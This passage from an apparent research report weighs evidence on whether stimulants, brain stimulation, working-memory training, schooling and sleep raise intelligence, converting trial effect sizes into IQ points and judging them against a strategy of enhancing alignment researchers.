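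The middle reading has a similar problem, because methylphenidate's benefits are concentrated in a few kinds of test. If it improved all ten subtests of an IQ battery by 0.21 standard deviations each, the total would rise by 2.1/7.4 = 0.28 standard deviations, or 4.3 points. But if it improved only the two subtests that depend most on concentration, by 0.4 each, the total would rise by 0.8/7.4 = 0.11 standard deviations, or 1.6 points. The pattern seems to support a gain of at most one or two IQ points, with little or no change in general intelligence.

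Modafinil's effect is harder to interpret because it is small and fairly even. Either a slight rise in general intelligence or being a little more awake would produce that pattern. *Cognitive effects of modafinil in student volunteers may depend on IQ* (2005), which combined two earlier trials with 89 students, favours the second explanation. It found the clearest benefits in tests of vigilance and speed, in which sleepiness matters most. On several measures, the group with an average IQ of 106 responded to the drug but the group with an average of 115.5 did not. The analysis was retrospective and the sample modest, so the difference between the groups may not replicate.

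The energy-drink result shows that the high reading can be badly wrong. If reaction time has a *g* loading of 0.3, an effect of 0.75 becomes a gain of almost 38 IQ points. A drink that millions of people consume would then count as strong amplification on Benson-Tilsen's scale.

None of this tests intelligence directly. Roberts and colleagues included no category for reasoning, and Ilieva and colleagues excluded studies of intelligence and creativity as outside their scope.

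### Exams, knapsacks and chess

In a typical test of sustained attention, people watch a stream of digits and press a button when a certain sequence appears. Research requires holding a problem in mind, choosing which approaches to try and noticing when one is failing. A few trials have used tasks that are more like research.

The least demanding of them was a mock exam. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts and answered 60 questions about them a day later. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average scores were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, which did not differ significantly.

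The title overstates the result. The published standard errors imply effects of about 0.16 for taking the drug before studying and 0.36 for taking it before the exam, similar in size to those Roberts and colleagues found in laboratory tests. With about 25 people in each group, only an effect of 0.57 or more would have been significant. The exam trial can rule out a very large benefit, but it is compatible with one of ordinary size.

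In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem. People see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pack the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. The obvious method of taking the items with the most value per unit of weight first often fails. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The first item has the best ratio, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is 9. The best selection is the other two, which are worth 14 together. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections, and no quick rule reliably finds the best one.

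Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took one of four treatments, in random order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil, or a placebo. Neither they nor the testers knew which one they had taken. After 90 minutes they attempted eight problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt and no feedback on their answers. They found the best selection about half the time.

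The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem than on placebo and moved items in or out of the knapsack 6 more times. On d-amphetamine they spent 19 seconds longer and made 7 more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and not significant. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones when taking the placebo.

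Despite the extra work, their chance of finding the best selection did not change significantly, and the average value of their selections fell slightly. Bowman and colleagues also measured the quality of effort, which they defined as the average value gained per move. It fell on all three drugs, by as much as if the problems had become one and a half steps harder on the study's five-step scale.

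Part of that fall comes from dividing by a larger number of moves. If someone reaches a value of 90 in 15 moves on the placebo and 21 on a drug, the gain per move drops from 6 to 4.3, although the answer is equally good. Stronger evidence comes from people's first full knapsack, which they packed before most of the extra moves. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best selection. That suggests people began less systematically, and extra persistence afterwards did not make up for it.

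The change varied from person to person. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between people's quality of effort on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. Luck can't easily explain this, because people who did well by luck should fall back to about the average, not below it. But the trial had only 40 participants, and nobody took the placebo twice, so it cannot show how stable their ranking would have been without drugs. Another reason for caution is that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on d-amphetamine, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

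If the reversal is real, it counts against a plan that relies on the most able researchers. Ordinary cognitive tests would not have revealed it. Participants also took standard tests of reaction speed, planning, working memory and inhibition, and neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs affected their knapsack performance.

Chess players are closer to researchers in that they have spent years becoming good at something difficult. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, recruited 39 male players. According to Quartz, their average IQ was 127 and their average chess rating was about 1700, the level of a strong amateur. On different days each man took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo, and played 20 games against a program set to his own level. He had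 15 minutes per game, and the program had six.

All three drugs slowed the players, who averaged 9 minutes 13 seconds per game on the drugs and 7 minutes 17 seconds on the placebo, according to Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin*. They therefore lost more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs significantly improved the players' results.

A benefit appeared only after the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time or adjusted for game length. With that adjustment, scores rose by 15% on modafinil, 13% on methylphenidate and 9% on caffeine, though the caffeine result was not significant. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the organization whose journal published the trial, puts the gain from the two prescription drugs at about 0.05 points per game. That is roughly the advantage of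 always playing White. A player who scores 50% against an equal opponent would score 55%, a difference of about 35 rating points.

Leaving out games lost on time could create some of that gain by itself. Suppose players score 50% overall with or without a drug, but lose 7% of their games on time with it and 3% without it. Those rates would give about the right total. After removing these games, the score is 50/93 = 53.8% on the drug and 50/97 = 51.5% on the placebo. The drug seems to add more than 2 percentage points, even if the players were about to lose all of the removed games anyway. Adjusting for game length does not solve the problem, because the drugs changed the length. Analyzing the quality of individual moves would have been more informative.

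Franke and colleagues attributed the better play to a greater ability or willingness to spend time on a decision (quoted in McClain, 2017, *Proven*). Even on the favourable analysis, they did not think the drugs had improved the players' thinking per minute. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggest that the drugs mainly stopped amateurs from replying too quickly, a habit coaches already teach beginners to avoid. Professionals have long practised dividing their time between positions, so they would have less to gain.

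These results are fairly consistent. The drugs made people spend longer on difficult problems. The extra time may have helped in chess, but only when players didn't run out of time, and it didn't help in the knapsack task.

The comparison with research has limits. Slower, more careful work may help more in research than in fast chess, because a researcher can usually spend an extra day checking a proof without the equivalent of losing on time. Researchers can also correct a disorganized start the next morning or ask a colleague to look at it, whereas a participant in the knapsack trial had four minutes alone. Bowman and colleagues also excluded anyone who had taken psychiatric drugs before and gave the rest fairly high doses. Someone used to a smaller dose might work more systematically. Finally, much of alignment research consists of working out what the problem is, while participants in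 the trial were given a defined problem with a best answer that a computer can find.

### More effort or more ability

Ability here means how good a person's work is for a given amount of time, and effort means how much time and work the person puts in. A drug can increase output through either, and it is not always clear from a test score which one changed. Someone who stays alert through an hour of dull questions will score higher than someone who drifts off, even if both can solve equally hard questions.

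Stimulants seem mostly to increase effort. In both the knapsack and chess trials, the clearest effects were on time and persistence. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a review, describes work by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made maths exercises more interesting to participants. Ilieva and colleagues also raise the possibility that healthy users take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for cognition. The main evidence against this view is the effect on delayed memory, which is 0.26 even after correction. That effect is hard to explain by extra hours, since everyone in a memory experiment usually studies for the same length of time, but concentrating harder during that time could still produce it.

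More effort would be valuable if it lasted. It belongs in a different place in the calculation, however, because an extra hour of work is not an IQ point. The simplest account of a researcher's output is

output = useful hours × output per hour

If a drug raises useful hours by a fraction *h* and lowers output per hour by a fraction *q*, output changes by a factor of (1 + *h*)(1 − *q*). For a researcher who does 6 useful hours of work a day, a pill that adds 45 minutes makes *h* 12.5%. If output per hour does not change, that day's output also rises by 12.5%. If output per hour falls by 5%, as a mild version of the knapsack result would suggest, output is multiplied by 1.125 × 0.95 = 1.069, a gain of 6.9%. A fall of about 11% would cancel the gain.

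These numbers are invented, because none of the trials above measured how much useful work people did over a day or a year. The extra hours also have to add to total working time. If the 45 minutes replace work the researcher would have done that evening, they add nothing, and if they replace sleep, the researcher may have to make up the lost sleep later. A researcher who takes the pill on two days in five gets two-fifths of the daily gain on average, so 6.9% becomes 2.8%.

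Adding this gain to the IQ points in the earlier table would be a mistake. If methylphenidate raises test scores because people try harder for longer, those points and the extra hours partly measure the same effect. A cautious calculation uses the hours and sets the gain in ability at or near zero.

The enhance-then-align strategy depends more on researchers' ability than on how many hours they work. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can recognize when their own theory is wrong, and these trials provide no evidence that working 45 minutes longer makes someone better at that. The extra time would be more useful if alignment turned out to need a large amount of ordinary, checkable research.

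### One dose, a few hours

Almost all of these results come from testing people during part of a day after a single dose. The studies that Ilieva and colleagues pooled began testing between 30 minutes and 4.5 hours after the dose. Roberts and colleagues aimed for each drug's peak, which comes about 2 hours after taking methylphenidate, 3 after d-amphetamine and 3.5 after modafinil. In the recent trial of caffeine and the commercial mixture, the researchers tested people 1, 3 and 5 hours after the dose and found no significant change in performance between those times, so caffeine's benefit for attention seems to last through a morning.

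Comparing the drug fairly with a lasting difference in IQ requires averaging its effect over all working hours, including those when it is absent. A gain of 1.6 points for 4 hours of an 8-hour working day averages 0.8 points over the day, and about 0.3 over the working week if the researcher takes the drug on two days in five. This assumes that a point is worth the same whenever it occurs. A researcher who could save the pill for the hardest hours of the week might gain somewhat more.

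Memory is a partial exception. In some of the delayed-memory experiments, people who took one dose before learning a list of words still remembered more of it a day or even a week later. A researcher who took a stimulant while studying a new field might therefore keep some of the benefit after the drug wore off, but only for material studied while it was active.

Regular use is the larger gap in the evidence. When a study gave a drug for more than one day, Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's results, to keep it comparable with the others. Ilieva and colleagues found just one eligible study of repeated doses and left it out for the same reason. With regular use, the benefit could shrink as the body adapts, or people could learn to manage the tendency to work too slowly. Roberts and colleagues also warn that methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse.

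## Brain stimulation, mental training and schooling

A stimulant wears off within hours, but researchers hope that brain stimulation, mental training and schooling leave people better at thinking after the session or course ends. A lasting effect would be worth more than an equally large one from a stimulant. These methods also give better evidence on whether a higher score means higher intelligence, because researchers can compare gains on the tasks people practised with gains on tasks they didn't.

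### Brain stimulation

In direct-current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak, steady current through the head, usually for 5 to 30 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it shifts their voltage, which makes firing more or less likely. Alternating-current stimulation uses a current that reverses direction rhythmically, with the aim of synchronizing the brain's own rhythms with it. In magnetic stimulation, a coil held near the head produces magnetic pulses, which induce electric currents in the tissue underneath.

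Nobody can yet reliably predict what a given current will do. Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, report that a direct current of 1 milliampere can make motor neurons less excitable while 2 milliamperes makes them more so, and that the effect of a constant current can reverse after 13 minutes. These results don't fit the usual account, in which neurons under the positive electrode become more excitable and those under the negative electrode less so. They also analysed 721 effects from 106 reports on healthy young adults to find the settings that work best. Most of the ten factors they examined, which included the current, its duration and the brain area targeted, made no consistent difference to performance.

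The best recent figures for direct current come from *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026), a meta-analysis of 23 randomized trials in healthy adults. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly and use it. Participants did between 1 and 20 sessions of mental training. In a typical trial, half the participants received real stimulation with the training, and the others received a sham, in which the device usually produces a brief tingle and then switches off. Since both groups trained, any difference between them is what the current added.

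The table converts the results using the low, middle and high readings from the drug section, again with an assumed *g* loading of 0.5.

| Outcome | *d* | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working-memory tests | 0.19† | 0.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| The tasks people had trained on | 0.42† | 0.9 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Other working-memory tasks | 0.13 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| All tests, at a later follow-up | 0.18 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

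† Statistically significant at *p* < 0.05.

The estimated benefit of stimulation for unpractised working-memory tasks is less than a third of that for practised ones, and its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.30. If stimulation had raised general intelligence, the two benefits should have been about equal. However, only nine trials tested the practised tasks, and the difference between the estimates narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.076). At follow-up the benefit had barely shrunk, which is encouraging, although its interval begins at zero.

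In the model Wang and colleagues fitted, true effects vary from one outcome to another with a standard deviation of about 0.56. If they are normally distributed around the average of 0.19, more than a third are negative, meaning that the current made performance worse. Almost none of this variation is between trials, which suggests that no laboratory has found much better settings than the others.

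Wang and colleagues rated 40 sets of results and judged only one to be at low risk of bias. They mention large, carefully designed trials of training with stimulation, in which real current had no consistent advantage over sham on the main outcomes. Expectation could account for some of the benefit in weaker trials. Hooyman, Haikalis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence and sources of placebo effects in transcranial direct current stimulation* that placebo effects may contribute to the benefits of direct current and that researchers have not measured them well.

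Studies of alternating current have a similar problem. Lee, Lee and Kang (2023), in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, pooled 56 studies of 1,797 people and found a small benefit. By Cohen's convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points by the simple rule. But most of the studies were crossover trials, so participants could compare the real current with the sham. In 23 studies, some participants noticed side effects such as tingling, itching or flickering lights, and another 22 did not report whether anyone had. People who know when the current is on may try harder. Nearly all the studies gave a single session, so they provide little evidence about lasting gains.

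The evidence on magnetic stimulation is too weak to justify a conversion. *Cognitive Effects Following Offline High-Frequency Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Xu, Nikolin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 53 studies of healthy adults, with an average of about 28 people each. It rated 38% of them at high risk of bias and had some concerns about all the rest. Few of the research teams had registered their plans in advance, so most could have chosen which results to report after seeing them. Magnetic stimulation is an established treatment for depression, and patients' thinking sometimes improves modestly after a course of it. That improvement could easily come from relieving the illness, which would not help a healthy researcher.

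For direct-current stimulation, the middle estimate of 2 points on unpractised tasks seems a reasonable upper limit, and the true gain in general intelligence may well be zero. Stimulation might help someone learn a specific skill, but a researcher would have to find a skill worth practising that way. The trials tested working-memory exercises, not skills such as writing proofs.

### Working-memory training

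The best-known exercise is the dual n-back task. Every few seconds, a square appears on a grid while a voice reads a letter. In the 2-back version, people press one key if the square is where it was two steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as two steps earlier. If the letters are K, T, K, R, the second K is a match. Once people can do this reliably, the program moves them to 3-back, then 4-back, so the task stays difficult.

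In 2008 Jaeggi, Buschkuehl, Jonides and Perrig reported that practising this task improved scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. De Simoni and von Bastian (2018) quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg's verdict that fluid intelligence was "trainable to a significant and meaningful degree". If the result had held up, it would have been remarkable for anyone hoping to enhance working researchers, because the training needs only a computer.

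The idea was plausible, because people with good working memory also tend to reason well. But it would work only if the training enlarged a capacity that people use for reasoning, and the training might just teach them tricks for the n-back task.

Psychologists therefore distinguish near transfer, in which people improve on tasks similar to the one they practised, from far transfer, in which they improve on tasks unlike it. For someone who has practised 2-back, doing better at 3-back is near transfer, while doing better on an IQ test would be far transfer. The enhance-then-align strategy needs gains at least as general as a better IQ score.

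*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications. The first three rows below give its results as summarized in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. The last row comes from *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022).

| Test taken after the training | *d* | IQ points by the simple rule |
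|---|---|---|
| The trained task, or one very like it | about 0.8 | 12 |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading and arithmetic | under 0.1 | under 1.5 |
| Far transfer in adults, with active controls and a correction for publication bias | 0.00 | 0 |

People tested on the exercise they had just practised could appear to gain 12 IQ points, but the same people would gain between 0 and 1.5 points on a test of reasoning.

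For n-back training alone, the estimates depend heavily on what the control group did. A passive control group takes the tests before and after but does nothing in between. An active one spends the same time on something else, such as a visual search task or an easy version of the exercise. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, the report of a trial that used both kinds, gives the figures from two meta-analyses of reasoning or fluid intelligence after n-back training:

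| Meta-analysis | Passive controls | Active controls | IQ points, passive | IQ points, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Au and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.06 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

The likely explanation is motivation. People who have spent weeks on a program meant to improve their minds may expect to do better on the final test and work harder at it, while people who have done nothing have no such expectation. An active control group should share at least some of this expectation, although *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, another trial, notes that an easy version of the exercise may be less convincing than one that gets harder.

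Not all the evidence supports this explanation. In the trial with both kinds of control group, the two groups did about equally well. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which the type of control group made no difference to the size of the training effect. So the large gap in Au and colleagues' figures may partly reflect other differences between the studies. The cause of the gap matters less because the estimates with active controls are small in both meta-analyses.

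Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses, with about 22,000 participants, covering working-memory training, music lessons, chess and video games, including games that involve exercise. Without corrections, the average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.8 IQ points. The effect was zero when they included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias. If those corrections are right, sampling error would leave an uncertainty of about half an IQ point either way.

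Gobet and Sala applied both corrections together, so their result does not show how much each one removes. They also had only three suitable samples for chess. The uncorrected figures show no sign that the kinds of training differ in effect once sampling error is taken into account. Chess and exercise games have little in common as mental exercises, so it would be odd if both improved intelligence by the same 1.8 points. Expecting to improve, and trying harder as a result, could easily have the same effect in both.

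Many researchers disagree with this approach. Gobet and Sala wrote partly in response to a 2019 article by 48 of them, which argued that each kind of training will have its own pattern of effects. If so, an average over all kinds could hide one that works. Gobet and Sala reply that people see patterns in noise. As an example, they describe 30 simulated studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, whose results a computer generated at random from a single true correlation of 0.33. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and were significant in 83% of the studies of large organizations but only half of those of small ones. Someone who didn't know the results were simulated might conclude that organization size affects the correlation.

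The null result seems convincing for programs like those in the trials, but they involved fairly little training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* mentions totals of 10 to 12 hours, and it would be surprising if so little practice changed an ability that stays stable for most of a lifetime. Someone could still argue that thousands of hours would work, and schooling comes closest to testing that.

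### Higher scores without higher intelligence

People also score higher the second time they take a test, because they know the format, waste less effort and may remember some of the questions. Taking an IQ test presumably doesn't make people more intelligent, so the gain is only in the score.

Trials correct for this by subtracting the control group's improvement. If the trained group goes from 100 to 106 and the control group from 100 to 104, the estimated effect of the training is 2 points, not 6. Someone who takes an IQ test, does n-back for a month and takes the test again has no control group, and would attribute the whole 6-point gain to the training. Self-experiments with exercise and meditation have the same weakness.

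The subtraction can also mislead in the other direction. The psychologist Thomas Redick noticed that in several apparently successful training studies, the control group's scores fell between the two tests. If the trained group stays at 100 and the control group drops to 98, the subtraction gives a benefit of 2 points although nobody improved. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, neither control group declined, and no group improved more than practice on the tests would explain.

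Working-memory training is a good case for VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's check, in which each gain divided by the test's *g* loading should come to the same number. Take a loading of 0.5 for the working-memory tasks and 0.8 for a good reasoning test:

- trained task: 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6
- other working-memory tasks: 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6
- reasoning: at most 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

These numbers are the rise in general intelligence that each test implies, in standard deviations. In IQ points, the implied rise is 24 for the trained task and less than 2 for the reasoning test. Other plausible loadings would change these figures but would not make them agree.

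Even if reasoning improved by the full 0.1, the implied rise in general intelligence would account for only 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.06 of the 0.8 gain on the trained task. More than nine-tenths of the gain was therefore specific to that task or similar ones. For this kind of training, the low reading is close to correct, and the high reading is wrong by a factor of at least 12.

### What a year of school adds

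School provides far more practice than any training program, on a much wider range of tasks. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but that is partly because people who score higher stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled studies with more than 600,000 participants in total that used one of three methods to separate the effect of education from this selection.

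One method compares people who had similar test scores as children but got different amounts of education. If those with more schooling score higher as adults, the schooling may be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because a childhood test measures ability with some error. Two children with the same score can differ in ability, and the more able one will tend to stay in school longer.

Another method uses changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Researchers compared men in areas that had already changed with men in areas that had not, using scores from the tests they all took for military service. By this comparison, a year of schooling added about 3.7 IQ points.

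The remaining method uses birthday cutoffs. Two children born a few days apart can be in different school years, so one has had an extra year of schooling at almost the same age. Researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each school year and look for a jump at the cutoff. A study of 12,000 Israeli children found jumps on all 12 of its tests, and the effect of a year of school was about twice that of a year of age.

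| Method | Datasets | IQ points per year of education | After correction for possible publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same childhood score, different schooling | 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Change in compulsory schooling | 12 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Birthday cutoff | 20 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| All combined | 42 | 3.4 | – |

These figures are the basis for the common statement that a year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. The lower end is more relevant for adults. The birthday-cutoff studies tested children who were 10 on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the effect lasts into adulthood. Many of these studies also used tests of reading, arithmetic and other material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Nearly half of all the datasets used the birthday-cutoff method, which is why the combined average is as high as 3.4.

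The other two methods mostly tested adults, and their results suggest a gain of 1 to 2 points per year of schooling that lasts for decades. Among people matched on childhood scores, the estimate falls from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83, but it does not fall with age in the studies of changes in the law. No drug or training program covered in this report has been shown to produce a gain that lasts as long.

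*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer education as a natural experiment and estimated a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of education. This method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only by keeping people in school, which is hard to establish.

### Does school raise general intelligence?

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used the simple rule to convert all their results to IQ points, whatever the test. Only 10 of their 142 results came from tests that, like a full IQ test, combined reasoning or memory with acquired knowledge. The rest came from narrower tests.

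Even so, the gains look much broader than those from n-back training. In the studies of changes in the law, people gained 2.3 points both on the combined tests and on tests of reasoning, memory and speed. If school improved only one narrow skill, the gain on a combined test would be a small fraction of that. School must therefore improve many skills, though these results don't show whether it does so by raising general intelligence.

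Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested this directly. They used data on 1,091 people who took ten varied tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11. They compared three statistical models, all of which accounted for the score at age 11. In the first, education affected the ten tests only through general intelligence. In the second, it affected general intelligence and also had extra effects on two particular tests. In the third, it affected individual tests directly and had no effect on general intelligence.

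The third model fitted best. Education had direct effects on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering a story. It had no detectable direct effect on the other three, which all test working memory (repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, and remembering a sequence of locations). The average gain of one or two points per year therefore seems to have come without much change in working memory, the capacity that n-back training tries to enlarge. An earlier analysis of the same people had also found no link between education and reaction time.

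A gain like this can still raise an IQ score. If a year of school improved seven of ten subtests by 0.1 standard deviations each, the total would rise by 0.7/7.4 = 0.095 standard deviations, or 1.4 IQ points. The adult studies found about the same gain, which could therefore have occurred without any change in general intelligence.

The Scottish result is not decisive. All three models fitted the data well in absolute terms. When Ritchie and colleagues accounted for childhood ability in a different way, the third model fitted only slightly better than the second, in which education does raise general intelligence. The data also come from one group of people, tested nearly 60 years apart, whose schooling was not randomly assigned. Three years later, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob considered the question open because so few studies had measured general intelligence separately from individual tests.

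Schooling plausibly has at least some general benefit. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* says schooling is mainly meant to teach particular knowledge and procedures, but suggests these can include better strategies for remembering and reasoning. Years of demanding mental work might also change the brain. And if Thomson was right that general intelligence is an overlap between many separate processes, improving scores on seven tests out of ten is a substantial step towards improving it.

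### People who already have doctorates

Multiplying the estimate by more years of study gives absurd results. At 3.4 IQ points a year, a second five-year doctorate would add 17 points, which is medium amplification on Benson-Tilsen's scale and a large enough gain that universities would have noticed it.

The studies measured something quite different from another year of study for a researcher. Raising the school-leaving age affects people who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed, and these reforms took effect at an average age of about 15. The birthday-cutoff studies mostly cover primary-school children. Only the studies that matched people on childhood scores cover the full range of education, including university, and they give the lowest estimate.

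Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that tested whether the gains from successive years of education add up. They thought the benefit of each further year would probably shrink and eventually level off. A person with a doctorate has had about 20 years of education, and whatever those years added is already part of their current ability.

The effect of extra schooling also depends on what it replaces. A 15-year-old who leaves school may take a job that requires little reading or abstract reasoning, so another year of school is a large change. An alignment researcher who returns to university gives up a year of reading papers, writing code and arguing about proofs. That work probably exercises the mind about as much as the courses would, so the net gain could be close to zero.

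More study can help a researcher without raising general intelligence. Someone who needs probability theory and doesn't know it will do better work after learning it. That gain depends on how well the course matches the problem, and an IQ conversion doesn't capture it.

It is also unclear how much the extra IQ points would help someone who gained them. As of 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their work or health. Raising the school-leaving age has improved health and wellbeing as well as test scores, but the extra schooling could have improved health and wellbeing independently of the scores.

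## Sleep

Most studies of sleep and thinking measure how much people's scores fall when they sleep only a few hours or not at all, compared with normal sleep. Converted into IQ points, the difference is the amount a tired person would recover by sleeping. If a sleepless night lowers a researcher's IQ score from 130 to 125, a good night's sleep brings it back to 130, not up to 135. The drug trials described earlier measured how much a pill improved the scores of people who were already rested, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable with those from sleep studies, even when the numbers are similar.

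Many people could benefit from more sleep. Crowley, Alderman and colleagues, who study sleep and memory, cite an estimate that a quarter of adults sleep less than the recommended amount.

### A night without sleep

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles covering 1,533 healthy adults, most of whom had stayed awake for 24 to 48 hours. Performance fell most on the simplest tests. In a typical test of simple attention, people watch a screen for several minutes and press a button whenever a signal appears. A lapse is a very slow or missing response.

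| Kind of test | Loss in standard deviations | 15 × *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention, lapses | 0.76 | 11.4 |
| Simple attention, reaction time | 0.73 | 11.0 |
| Working memory, accuracy | 0.56 | 8.3 |
| Complex attention, accuracy | 0.48 | 7.2 |
| Short-term memory, recall | 0.38 | 5.7 |
| Processing speed, accuracy | 0.25† | 3.7 |
| Reasoning and acquired knowledge, accuracy | 0.13† | 1.9 |

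† Not statistically significant.

Lim and Dinges tried to divide each loss by the spread of the changes in score, which is normally the wrong spread for an IQ conversion. But in their own laboratory, people's rested and tired scores correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6, and at 0.5 the two versions of *d* are equal, so correcting for this would change most of these figures by no more than about 10%. If scores on reasoning tests correlate more strongly than that, the loss on reasoning is even smaller than the table suggests.

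The reasoning figure matters most here, but it is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 0.2. Two of the studies used Raven's matrices, the abstract reasoning test from the creatine trial. One, with 16 people, found a loss of 0.92 standard deviations, but the other, with 24, found an improvement of 0.20. At least two other studies, one of them with 76 people, are entered in the analysis with an effect of exactly 0.00. Real data rarely produce an exact zero, so these entries probably stand for results that the original researchers described only as "not significant". If so, the true average loss could be somewhat larger. The category also includes tests of knowledge such as vocabulary, which people are unlikely to lose overnight.

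Even so, the gap between attention and reasoning is too wide to dismiss. One explanation is that tired people can still concentrate on something interesting but struggle to stay alert during a dull task. Lim and Dinges found smaller losses on complex attention tests than on simple ones, which fits this explanation. Some of the complex tests differ from the simple ones only in requiring a choice between two buttons, which makes them harder and perhaps more engaging. Boredom can't be the whole explanation, because working memory suffered more than complex attention did. Another theory is that sleep loss particularly impairs the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control.

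The two ends of the table give very different results when converted separately. The last column assumes a *g* loading of 0.3 for simple attention and 0.8 for reasoning.

| Test | IQ points lost if only this task suffers | 15 × *d* | IQ points lost if the whole effect runs through *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention, lapses | 1.5 | 11.4 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The attention result can be accurately reported as 0.76 standard deviations, but calling it a loss of 11 IQ points after a sleepless night would be misleading because it comes from a button-pressing test. The high reading is worse, since it implies that one night awake would take a researcher from an IQ of 130 to 92, below the population average. A fall in general intelligence large enough to cause the lapses would also have lowered reasoning scores by about 2 standard deviations, and the measured loss was 0.13.

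The loss on a full IQ test would probably lie between the two nominal figures. Suppose a test has ten subtests, two of working memory, two of processing speed and six of reasoning or knowledge. If the score on each fell by the amount in the first table, the total loss would be 2 × 0.56 + 2 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.13 = 2.4 standard deviations of a single subtest. Dividing by 7.4, as before, gives 0.32 standard deviations of the full score, or about 5 IQ points. Most of that loss would come from the four memory and speed subtests.

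*A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) covers the ability to hold back a response. It combined 24 studies of 712 healthy adults, some kept awake all night and others allowed only short sleep. Performance fell by 0.48 standard deviations on a common test in which people press a button for the letters A to D but not for X. It fell by the same amount on a test in which people must cancel a response they have already begun, although a correction for missing studies reduced that second figure to 0.36. For comparison, methylphenidate improved the same ability by 0.27 standard deviations in rested people. Only seven of the 24 studies randomized people to groups or balanced the order of the tests. If the others usually tested people rested first and tired second, practice would have made the measured loss too small.

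None of these tests involves judging which of several research ideas is worth a year's work. Lim and Dinges left out studies of decision-making because their outcomes were too varied to average. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* reviews studies of how well people switch between rules or ways of thinking. Eight studies found that sleep loss impaired this ability, six found no decline and two found some improvement. A total score can also hide a change in how people decide. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment with a model that separates the parts of a decision. After losing sleep, people responded less to differences in value between their options, and their choices became more random. A small loss on a reasoning test is therefore only weak evidence that a tired researcher's judgement is sound.

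### A short night

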